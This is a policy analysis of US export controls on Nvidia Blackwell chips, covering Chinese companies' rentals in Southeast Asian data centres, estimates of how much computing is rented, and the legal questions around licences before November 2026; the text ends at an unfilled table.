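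### Indonesia

Indonesia has long lacked a dedicated strategic trade law like Malaysia's or Singapore's. Its 2014 Trade Law gives the government a general power to prohibit or restrict exports, including for national security. The government could use that power to stop chips from leaving the country, but it does not by itself create a permit system for AI chips or a duty to report who uses them.

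Indonesia's government has responded cautiously to the November rule. It first reviewed the possible effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On 27 November the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia. Such cooperation would suit Indonesia, which wants to import more computing and has few chips of its own to bargain with.

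Indonesian officials were already worried about this dependence. In July 2026 a deputy minister described Indonesia as "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). The same article reports an official warning that other countries were using technology chokepoints as weapons. A chokepoint is a stage of production that a few companies or countries control, such as the design of advanced AI chips. The warning fits both American licensing of Blackwell servers and Chinese licensing of rare earths.

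### Thailand

Thailand's relevant law is a 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. It covers exports, re-exports, transhipment, transit and brokering of goods with both civil and military uses, and lets officials act against unlisted goods they suspect are linked to such weapons. BIS cites such weapons as one reason for its own chip controls, so the two laws overlap. But a Thai official would need to connect a particular shipment to a weapons programme. That would be hard if the buyer were a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot, and harder still if the company only rented chips that stayed in Thailand.

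Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 per cent of data-centre capacity in both Thailand and Malaysia is linked to China through owners or tenants. For the four countries together, the estimate is 32 per cent based on known owners and tenants, and would rise to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover all data-centre capacity, so they do not show how many Blackwell chips Chinese companies use, but they suggest that the Thai and Malaysian governments would find it expensive to turn Chinese companies away.

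### Neutrality, sovereignty and supply

Southeast Asian governments want money from both the United States and China, though each weighs this differently against other considerations. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that the region has drawn billions of dollars in pledges from American and Chinese technology companies, partly by professing neutrality. Malaysia, for example, would find neutrality hard to give up. It would put its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit, at risk if it refused to cooperate with Washington. Its data centres also depend heavily on Chinese tenants, and it would lose many of them if it banned Chinese investors.

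Under the Export Administration Regulations, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over American chips wherever they go, but Malaysian and Singaporean courts apply their own countries' laws. Suppose a Singaporean neocloud buys 64 B200 servers, with 512 chips, and declares them for Johor. If it secretly sends them to Shenzhen with false papers, it may have committed offences in Malaysia and Singapore as well as under U.S. law. If it installs them in Johor and openly rents them to a developer in Shanghai, its customs declaration is accurate and the chips stay in Malaysia. The rental could still require a U.S. licence, because the chips' combined total processing performance is about 18.4 million, above the new American threshold of 12 million for remote access. The host governments have good reasons of their own to punish the false papers, but if they punished the rental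 they would be enforcing American policy.

Host governments may have no duty to enforce the EAR, but they cooperate because Washington can cut off the supply of Blackwell chips to their data centres. After the rule took effect, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to Indonesia and other Southeast Asian countries, according to *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* (Almira, 2026). Washington therefore has much more influence over new projects than over finished ones, which already have their chips.

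### The American reply

The U.S. Commerce Department singles out these countries because, it says, they and Brazil "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". On this view, the United States may require licences for chips sent to countries that exercise their right not to enforce American controls. Lax enforcement then leads to tighter restrictions, which burden honest buyers as well as smugglers.

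Johari's demand for manifests does not really answer this, because he is asking for the kind of evidence a prosecutor would need against a particular company, while the Commerce Department can make licensing decisions based on risk. His complaint about missing records even helps the American case, since a ministry that does not know who imported the chips cannot be confident that they are still in Malaysia. Malaysia could reply that Washington shares the blame if it knows who the buyers are and withholds their names. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry similarly complains that the U.S. Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng.

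The rule's design also suggests that Washington is judging companies as well as countries. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the new country licence requirement if they meet reporting conditions, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). An American data centre and a Malaysian one in Johor therefore face different rules, even though they are under the same customs service and police. Stricter Malaysian policing would weaken the argument about diversion, but it would not by itself remove the difference in treatment. It also would not address the separate American objection to Chinese companies renting chips that stay where they are.

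Wen reports that members of Congress were pushing to add several export-control measures to the annual U.S. defence bill. The possibility of more restrictions gives the host governments a reason to show results quickly, even while they dispute the principle.

### China's objections

China's commerce and foreign ministries condemned the rule on 17 November, the day after its announcement. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for American laws that apply to conduct outside the United States. Its complaint here is that the United States has no right to interfere in business between a Chinese tenant and a Malaysian landlord in Malaysia.

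In November, the Commerce Ministry similarly accused the United States of having "arbitrarily interfered" in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also asked for consultation. In June, after BIS restated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, the ministry had only urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" and end discriminatory measures, Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports.

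The United States and China disagree about whether a country keeps authority over its technology after selling it. The United States says it does, because the chips would not exist without American designs and software. China disputes this, but its case is weaker because it has made a similar claim itself. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 would have required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Those rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and China suspended them under the trade truce.

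### Domestic chips

Beijing defends the rentals even though its industrial policy is to move Chinese developers to domestic chips. A project that runs on rented Blackwells in Johor does not need Huawei's chips. But Beijing also wants Chinese models to keep up with American ones, and for that developers need more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can supply.

Garcia Herrero describes this as a trade-off between relying less on American chips and having enough advanced chips for training. Garcia Herrero's benchmark puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55 to 75 per cent below that of Nvidia's H100, so a company would need two to four of them to match one H100, before counting any losses from connecting more chips together. This is much less favourable to Huawei than the House select committee's view that an earlier chip, the Ascend 910C, roughly matches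 the H100, though such comparisons depend heavily on what one measures. Supply is also a problem, because Chinese AI chip designers compete with phone and car chipmakers for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

Renting chips abroad eases the trade-off, because Chinese companies can train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while factories at home expand and engineers adapt their software to Huawei chips. A cutoff would end that access, but Nvidia's allies warn that it would also shift companies to Chinese chips, which Beijing wants. The Chinese government can therefore want the rule withdrawn and still use it to argue for self-reliance.

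### Rare earths and the truce

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over rare earths. If it withholds export licences, foreign manufacturers of motors, electronics and weapons can run short of magnets long before anyone can build new mines and refineries. U.S. officials take the threat seriously because the shortages could affect industries far beyond chipmaking.

For now the trade truce limits the use of this weapon. It runs until 10 January 2027, as Garcia Herrero says, and both governments have confirmed that date. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping reached the original truce in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and it was due to expire on 10 November 2026. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

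China put its side of the extension into effect on 9 November. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists what Beijing agreed to:

- Its Commerce Ministry extended export-control waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies until 10 January 2027.
- It kept on hold its measures against 11 American companies on its unreliable entities list and 16 on its export control list.
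- Its cabinet suspended an additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods for another two months, while keeping a 10 per cent tariff.
- Its Transport Ministry extended the suspension of special port fees on ships with links to the United States.

BIS announced the remote-access rule one week later. Both Chinese ministries said it went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed, but the countermeasures they threatened were conditional and unspecified. Beijing could let the mineral waivers lapse in January without announcing a new sanction. Doing so would hurt Chinese exporters, risk the return of American tariffs and give other countries more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. The threat may therefore be more useful to Beijing in the negotiations than the embargo would be.

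Garcia Herrero expects the future of the chip controls to depend on talks between Washington and Beijing before the deadline. Bessent has said the United States is open to either a larger deal or continuing the existing arrangement. If the two governments bargain over the rule, they could change the terms for data centres in Johor, Batam and Bangkok without Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand taking part.

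## How much Blackwell computing Chinese companies rented in the region

There is no public count of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia, but journalists have uncovered individual deals and analysts have tried to estimate a total. In the two Blackwell rentals with the clearest figures, a Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, and ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 in Malaysia. Most estimates of all the computing Chinese companies rent worldwide are at least seven times as large as these two deals combined, but they include older chips.

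### Hard drives in Malaysia, March 2025

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a June Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The Journal reported that they wanted to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China.

Carrying data by plane can be faster than uploading it. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, would take about three months to upload at a steady one gigabit per second. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is much smaller and would take a little over two hours at the same speed.

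Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in the country and data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but circumventing export controls was illegal. Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry said Beijing requires Chinese companies to obey local laws and opposes pressure on other countries to limit their cooperation with China. The export permit that Malaysia introduced about four weeks later would not have affected the engineers.

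This was probably a precursor to the Blackwell rentals. Fortune's article mentions only "advanced Nvidia chips", and by then Nvidia had been shipping Blackwell in large numbers for just a few months.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* traces the chips to Aivres, which buys chips from Nvidia in California and builds AI servers. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, bought the servers from Aivres, and INF Tech used them in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. It also mentions claims that Inspur, a Chinese technology company that Washington has blacklisted for working with China's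 military, partly owns Aivres.

The reported numbers are consistent with each other. Indosat had 32 GB200 racks, and at 72 GPUs per rack that makes 2,304 chips.

This is a small cluster for training a frontier model. Running at their theoretical peak, its 2,304 chips would need about 200 days for a training run of 10^26 operations, and much longer in practice. But they could finish a run a hundredth of that size in two days at peak speed, and a company that makes tools for banks and hospitals may never need a larger run. The cluster would still be well above the November 2026 rule's threshold for remote access. Its combined total processing performance is about 92 million, more than seven times that threshold.

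### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud in Malaysia

ByteDance's plan was about 16 times as large. On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian cloud provider, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Aolani would own and operate the systems, according to Particle.news, and was buying them from Aivres, which also supplied the servers in Jakarta. Reuters reported that ByteDance wanted the computing for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

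The 36,000 chips that news reports called B200s are probably the slightly faster Blackwell GPUs found in GB200 modules. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* identifies the systems as NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each, so 500 racks would contain exactly 36,000. An ordinary B200 server holds eight chips, so 500 servers would contain only 4,000. At their theoretical peak, 36,000 of the GB200 GPUs could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 13 days.

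The main uncertainty is how much of this hardware Aolani installed. The planned hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, or roughly $69,000 per chip, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4 per cent of the planned amount. Even if all of that were Blackwell racks bought at the same price, Aolani would have had only about 1,400 chips. Any racks that had not reached Malaysia by late November 2026 would probably now need a U.S. licence.

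TechNode Global noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report. Aolani told Reuters that it follows export-control rules. Nvidia said that it considered the deal consistent with those rules and had no objection to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia's response is strong evidence that there was a deal, but not of how many racks arrived.

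The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also negotiating for more chips in Indonesia. A company may negotiate with several providers and sign with only some of them, so adding up every reported negotiation would overstate the total rented.

### Alibaba, Tencent and a larger ByteDance cluster

Some reports describe a trend without giving an amount. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot, the newspaper's sources, who had direct knowledge of the work, said Chinese companies had shifted steadily towards foreign data centres since Washington moved to tighten chip controls in April 2025. The data centres belonged to foreign companies.

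Alibaba was also the main customer of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion. The New York Times found that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips over several years. The number of those chips that should count as regional rentals depends on where they are now.

Tencent made its best-known deal outside the region. In December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to Tan's article for the Carnegie Endowment. That is $80,000 per chip, but this is a rental price, so it isn't comparable with the hardware cost in the Aolani plan. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to the same article.

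The largest rental may be ByteDance's from the American cloud company Oracle, which has received much less attention. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that ByteDance is Oracle's biggest customer. Their largest cluster is in Southeast Asia, and a rough forecast was that it might reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, a later Blackwell chip, in the summer of 2026. That would be around seven times the size of the Aolani plan. The actual chips may be of several kinds.

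### Comparing the deals

Analysts often convert different chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia's older H100, or H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers. By that measure, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a GPU in a GB200 as about 2.5. Other measures give somewhat different ratios, because Blackwell's advantage depends on the number format and on how much data the chips must move.

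| Rental | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Stage when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,800 | In use |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 91,000 | Planned |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 34,000 | Contract agreed |

Under the Aolani plan, ByteDance could have rented more computing from one provider than the reported U.S. limit on H200 sales would have let it buy. The U.S. government reportedly limits each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200 chips, but there was no such limit on rentals as of May 2026, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, though it has more memory.

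### Estimates of everything China rents

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026. It expects the share to reach 32 per cent by 2027, as Garcia Herrero reports. Behind these percentages are estimates of the number of chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives IFP's figures as follows:

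| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing accessed remotely, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| China's total, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote share, calculated from these figures | 22% | 32% |

The difference between 22 and 23 per cent is probably due to rounding. IFP's total includes chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. IFP expects chips designed in the United States to make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. If all the rented chips are American designs, they would account for about half of that share, and legal imports and smuggled chips would account for the rest.

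The 2027 figure was forecast in October 2026, before BIS announced the remote-access rule, so it is best read as an estimate of what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule. IFP also used its findings to call for tighter restrictions on cloud access, so it had a policy interest, though other analysts have reached similar estimates for 2026.

King calculated a range instead of a single total. The upper limit comes from working out how many chips anyone could rent:

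1. The research group Epoch AI estimates that companies sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s between 2022 and the end of 2025. This covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.
2. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services, which leaves about 16 million.
3. Subtracting the computing that American frontier laboratories use leaves about 11 million.
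4. After a closer look at the smaller buyers, King concludes that about 9 million are available to rent.

Chinese companies would reach the upper limit only if they rented every available chip in the world. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from deals reported in the press and other public sources. King thinks the true figure is probably close to this lower limit if the reports are accurate. But the main finding is that nobody knows the actual number, because cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as King is aware, do not tell the U.S. government either.

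In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies own or remotely use a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the total is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. According to King, ChinaTalk's analysts estimated that about 1 million of these were rented. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs to see how much the answer varies.

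The three estimates of rented computing are fairly close, at 670,000, about 1 million and 1 million. They may not be fully independent, since anyone estimating China's rentals is likely to start from the same few press reports. The analysts disagree much more about how much computing China has apart from its rentals. Subtracting the rented chips leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's central estimate and 3.6 million in IFP's. King writes that 670,000 rented chips would raise China's computing by more than 60 per cent, which implies a total of only about 1.1 million without them.

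This disagreement explains much of the difference between the published percentages. They also differ because some give rented computing as a share of the total, while others give it as an increase over what China already has. If a company owns 100 chips and rents 30 more, the rental increases its computing by 30 per cent but makes up 23 per cent of the total. IFP's 23 per cent is a share and King's 60 per cent is an increase, so the two figures look further apart than they are.

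All these estimates are worldwide. Garcia Herrero writes that Southeast Asia accounts for two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand. Two-thirds of IFP's estimate of 1 million is about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which matches King's worldwide lower limit only by coincidence. If all the chips rented in the region were Blackwells, there would be somewhat fewer than 300,000. The actual number of Blackwells should be lower, because Chinese companies were renting older Nvidia chips before Blackwell existed and many of those are still useful.

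Even if Aolani completed its plan, the two regional deals in the table would total about 97,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a seventh of that regional figure. The Oracle cluster could account for most of the rest. If it did, one large American provider would supply much of China's rented computing in Southeast Asia, and a rule aimed only at small local neoclouds would not cover that provider.

### Data centres with Chinese owners or tenants

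Other researchers have counted data centres, whose owners and locations are easier to discover than the chips inside. Garcia Herrero estimates the China-linked share of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32 per cent in the base case, with an upper limit of 63 per cent. The base case includes only known Chinese links, while the upper limit adds all capacity with unknown tenants, which is nearly as large. It is very unlikely that all of these tenants are Chinese, but some probably are, since Chinese companies sometimes rent through shell companies.

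The New York Times examined investment filings, trade records and industry data on 85 large data centres in the same four countries. It found that companies with Chinese customers or partial Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them, or 34 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*. This share is close to Garcia Herrero's base case, which gives some support to both estimates. But the Times counted every data centre equally, whatever its size, so the two methods could easily have produced different results.

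Three of the published percentages are similar by chance. Garcia Herrero's 32 per cent is a share of data-centre capacity in four countries, and the Times figure of 34 per cent is a share of large buildings there. IFP's 32 per cent for 2027 is the share of China's computing that comes from foreign data centres worldwide, so it does not confirm the other two figures.

### From buildings to chips

The number or capacity of data centres linked to China does not show how much Blackwell computing Chinese companies rent. Suppose one data centre in Johor draws 100 megawatts, is one-tenth owned by a Chinese group, and rents all its space to Malaysian banks for storing records. Another draws 20 megawatts and belongs to an American fund, and ByteDance rents all of it for B200 servers. A count of buildings with Chinese owners or customers would include both, and a capacity estimate might count all 120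 megawatts as linked to China. But Chinese companies would be renting Blackwell chips only in the smaller building, which could power at most about 11,000 of them, and fewer after allowing for cooling.

A data centre's investors and its main tenant are often from different countries. Bain Capital, an American private-equity firm, helped establish Bridge Data Centres in 2017, and Bridge opened a facility for ByteDance in Malaysia in 2022. Bridge could be called American based on its investors, but Garcia Herrero links it to China because of its main tenant. Bridge and another operator, DayOne, hold 35 per cent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance.

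The Bridge facility also shows why having a Chinese tenant does not mean a data center has Blackwell chips. It opened more than two years before Blackwell servers were widely available, so it must have started with other equipment. The owner or tenant may have installed newer chips since then, but the opening date and the building's size do not show whether either did. ByteDance also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver videos.

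Nvidia's sales billed to Singapore grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, but the bills do not identify who eventually used the chips. A survey of cloud providers would be more informative but hard to carry out, because Nvidia lists more than 1,000 cloud partners, about a third of them in Asia, and a Chinese company can split its work among several.

Long contracts, which are common in the region, also complicate estimates because they can cover chips that a provider has not yet installed. Researchers who count signed contracts will therefore get a larger total than those who count only running chips, and both totals can be correct.

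### American money

American investors helped pay for many of the data centres that Chinese companies use. The New York Times examined companies that have Chinese ties and build, equip or run data centres in the region. It found that American banks, hedge funds and state pension managers had put almost $7.5 billion into them by the end of September 2026. Faisal notes that this funding is legal and that some of the companies openly advertise their Chinese partnerships.

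Bridge, which collects rent from ByteDance in Malaysia, secured about $2.8 billion in 2025 from international banks, among them Citigroup and JPMorgan. California's pension fund for public employees and other state pension funds also back the company, so they depend to a very small extent on ByteDance's rent.

The $7.5 billion measures investment in whole companies, which may have other customers and operate in other countries, so it is not the cost of the computing that Chinese companies rent. It also includes investment in suppliers, whose investors may have no stake in any data centre. The chips for the Aolani plan alone would have cost a third of the $7.5 billion.

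According to the Carnegie Endowment article, American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and much of the region's computing will probably serve Chinese customers. A hyperscaler that builds a data centre and rents computing to ByteDance still owns the data centre. The Times total covers financial investors' money in companies with Chinese relationships, so adding it to the hyperscalers' spending would mix two kinds of investment and might count some projects twice.

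Fifteen Chinese banks also pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in Southeast Asia. This was 64 per cent of the loan, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. Garcia Herrero found only $3.6 billion in loans to individual projects that earn more than 80 per cent of their revenue from China-linked business, partly because data are scarce. The ByteDance loan is about eight times as large, which suggests that much of the lending goes to parent companies and does not appear in records of particular data centres.

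American private-equity firms own four of the region's ten largest data-centre operators, and all four owners are considering selling. Sale prices will depend partly on how much of the rent comes from Chinese tenants, so potential buyers have a strong reason to ask for the tenant lists and contracts that outside researchers lack.

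## Whether the rentals and purchases were lawful before November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia from a provider with no Chinese parent, but it needed a U.S. licence to buy them through a subsidiary there. Lawyers and officials disagree about some arrangements that fall between the two, such as a local company buying servers to serve a single Chinese tenant. The rules for renting and buying differed because BIS had advised companies for years that computing power was a service, and then wrote its chip controls to cover deliveries of hardware.

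### Computing power as a service

BIS issues advisory opinions to answer companies' questions about how the EAR apply to their business. In a January 2009 opinion, it concluded that the EAR do not cover the service of letting customers run calculations on a company's computers over a network. The computers stay where they are, while the customer uses them remotely and receives the results of its own calculations.

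BIS treated software similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency long held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on the company's American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

In 2014, BIS reaffirmed its view of computing capacity. Wiley concludes that, before the November 2026 rule, U.S. controls did not stop data centres from giving users remote access to hardware that would have needed a licence to be exported to those users' countries.

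However, the opinions interpreted the regulations without amending them, so BIS could later read them differently. The earlier opinion also came more than 13 years before BIS controlled AI chips. The opinions covered only the service. The shipment of chips to the data centre remained subject to the EAR, and most of the later disputes are about that shipment.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a perceived gap in BIS's authority over remote access, which helped persuade the House to pass the bill. The House vote is some evidence that legislators thought the rentals were lawful, though Congress also passes laws to settle points that are in doubt.

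### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule required licences to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It generally did not restrict Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips and use them there.

BIS changed this with rules it announced in October 2023. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS meant to close loopholes in the previous year's controls while keeping the licence requirement for all of China. The rules included the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. From then on, anyone selling a chip for delivery in Singapore had to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered.

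Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, after the headquarters test took effect. If BIS is right that the test has applied ever since it took effect, Chinese subsidiaries have always needed a licence to buy Blackwell chips.

By October 2023, BIS had also written that China might use cloud services to undermine the chip controls, and had asked the public how it should respond. But it did not restrict cloud rentals then, which makes it harder to argue that the 2023 rule already covered them.

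The details of the headquarters test became important later. BIS classifies the most powerful data-centre chips, including Blackwell, as 3A090.a and computers containing them as 4A090.a. Less powerful chips and their computers are classified as 3A090.b and 4A090.b. The November 2023 requirement covered both the ".a" and ".b" items, along with related products (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS put the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, which contains controls based on who will use an item and what for.

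### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to send the most powerful chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and approved companies. It would also have controlled some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were in the middle group of countries. Each could have imported chips with a combined total processing performance of about 790 million through 2027, not counting chips for specially approved operators. The 36,000 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would have far exceeded that limit, with a total of about 1.3 billion if they were B200s or 1.44 billion if they were the faster GPUs in GB200 racks. The Diffusion Rule would therefore have made very large rentals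 difficult, even without restricting remote access.

The AI diffusion rule never had this effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule took effect immediately but exporters did not have to follow its licensing requirements until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them and would replace the rule. BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

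This caused confusion because the Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test. BIS no longer needed a separate provision for Chinese subsidiaries buying ".a" chips if every buyer in the world needed a licence, so it took these chips out of the old provision in section 744.23 and covered them in section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. A seller with a Chinese customer in Singapore could then reason as follows:

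1. Before January 2025, section 744.23 required a licence for this sale.
2. The Diffusion Rule removed Blackwell and other ".a" chips from that provision.
3. The licence requirement for them is now in section 742.6, in text that the Diffusion Rule added.
4. BIS has announced that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.
5. So the old provision no longer covers the sale, and BIS is not enforcing the new one.

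The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that BIS's announcement left it unclear whether the older controls on Chinese-owned buyers had also been suspended. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" that may have led companies to break the rules inadvertently. Neither firm names a seller that acted on the belief that the older controls were suspended.

### Training models for Chinese companies

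On the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS also published a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. It warned that three activities might require a licence:

- sending chips to a foreign data centre that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China;
- changing the use or user of chips already in a data centre so that they train such models;
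- providing support for such training, if the supporter is a "U.S. person", which includes American citizens and companies.

The warning applied when the party knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS was describing how its existing controls applied to AI, and did not say that all training for Chinese companies needed a licence. A Malaysian provider could still rent chips to a Shanghai company to train a commercial chatbot. If the provider knew that the model would analyse satellite photographs for a Chinese military intelligence unit, it could need a licence to buy the chips, even though the unit would never receive them.

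The military condition is narrow because BIS's military-intelligence controls cover intelligence and reconnaissance organisations and work that supports them. A company does not fall under the controls merely because the Chinese army might someday use its chatbot. The controls are stricter for Americans. An American cloud company may not knowingly support Chinese military intelligence without a licence, even through a service that involves no export. This restriction would apply to Oracle's services for its Chinese customers, for example, but not in the same way to a neocloud registered in Singapore.

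Separate guidance that BIS issued that day on Huawei's Ascend chips shows how the agency can infer knowledge from general facts. According to Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), BIS said that Huawei probably needed a U.S. licence to have the chips made, because their production relied on American technology or machines. There was therefore a "high probability" that someone had broken the rules if no licence existed, and a company that used the chips could be breaking them too.

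Covington compares this with BIS's approach to aircraft in 2022 and 2023. After BIS restricted American aircraft and parts for Russia and Belarus, it warned that companies could break the law by servicing planes that had flown there without a licence. Similarly, a Malaysian company could break the EAR by repairing or operating a Blackwell server that it knew had been sold unlawfully to a Chinese subsidiary.

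### BIS's answer in May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not publicly address the confusion about Chinese subsidiaries until 31 May 2026, more than a year after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In response to questions it had received, BIS said it was still enforcing the November 2023 requirement for ".a" chips.

Its explanation distinguishes the new licence requirements in section 742.6 from the older ones. The Diffusion Rule created a requirement to get a licence to supply Blackwell chips to, say, a Malaysian bank, and BIS was not enforcing that requirement. But a licence had been required for a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary since 2023. BIS had only moved that requirement within the regulations, so the May 2025 announcement did not suspend it.

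BIS has the better legal argument. In May 2025 it promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's *new* requirements, but as Greenberg Traurig point out, the announcement neither repealed the rule nor changed any requirement from before 2025. The Diffusion Rule also moved only the ".a" items, so the original control on weaker ".b" chips stayed in section 744.23. Under the sellers' reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would therefore have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for Blackwells, which BIS is unlikely to have intended.

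Still, BIS was largely to blame for the confusion. It wrote the text, announced that it would not enforce part of it, and did not explain which part until a year later. American courts can set aside a penalty if the government did not give fair warning of what a rule required. A seller could argue that it had no such warning, especially if its lawyers had advised that no licence was necessary. BIS could reply that the seller should have asked for an advisory opinion before shipping thousands of chips to a Chinese-owned buyer.

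This defence is strongest for sales between 13 May 2025 and 31 May 2026. A company that sold Blackwell chips to a Chinese subsidiary in 2024 could not have been misled by the rule, because it did not exist yet.

BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who were already running the chips and otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them. These activities closely match those listed in a general prohibition in the EAR on dealing with items involved in a violation. The protection did not allow operators to buy more chips or excuse any violation by the original seller.

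BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. Greenberg Traurig suggests this may signal closer attention to enforcement and advises companies to review their past sales.

### Three ways to get the same chips

These rules lead to different results for three arrangements that could give engineers in Shanghai exactly the same computing power:

| Arrangement | Was a U.S. licence necessary before 19 November 2026? |
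|---|---|
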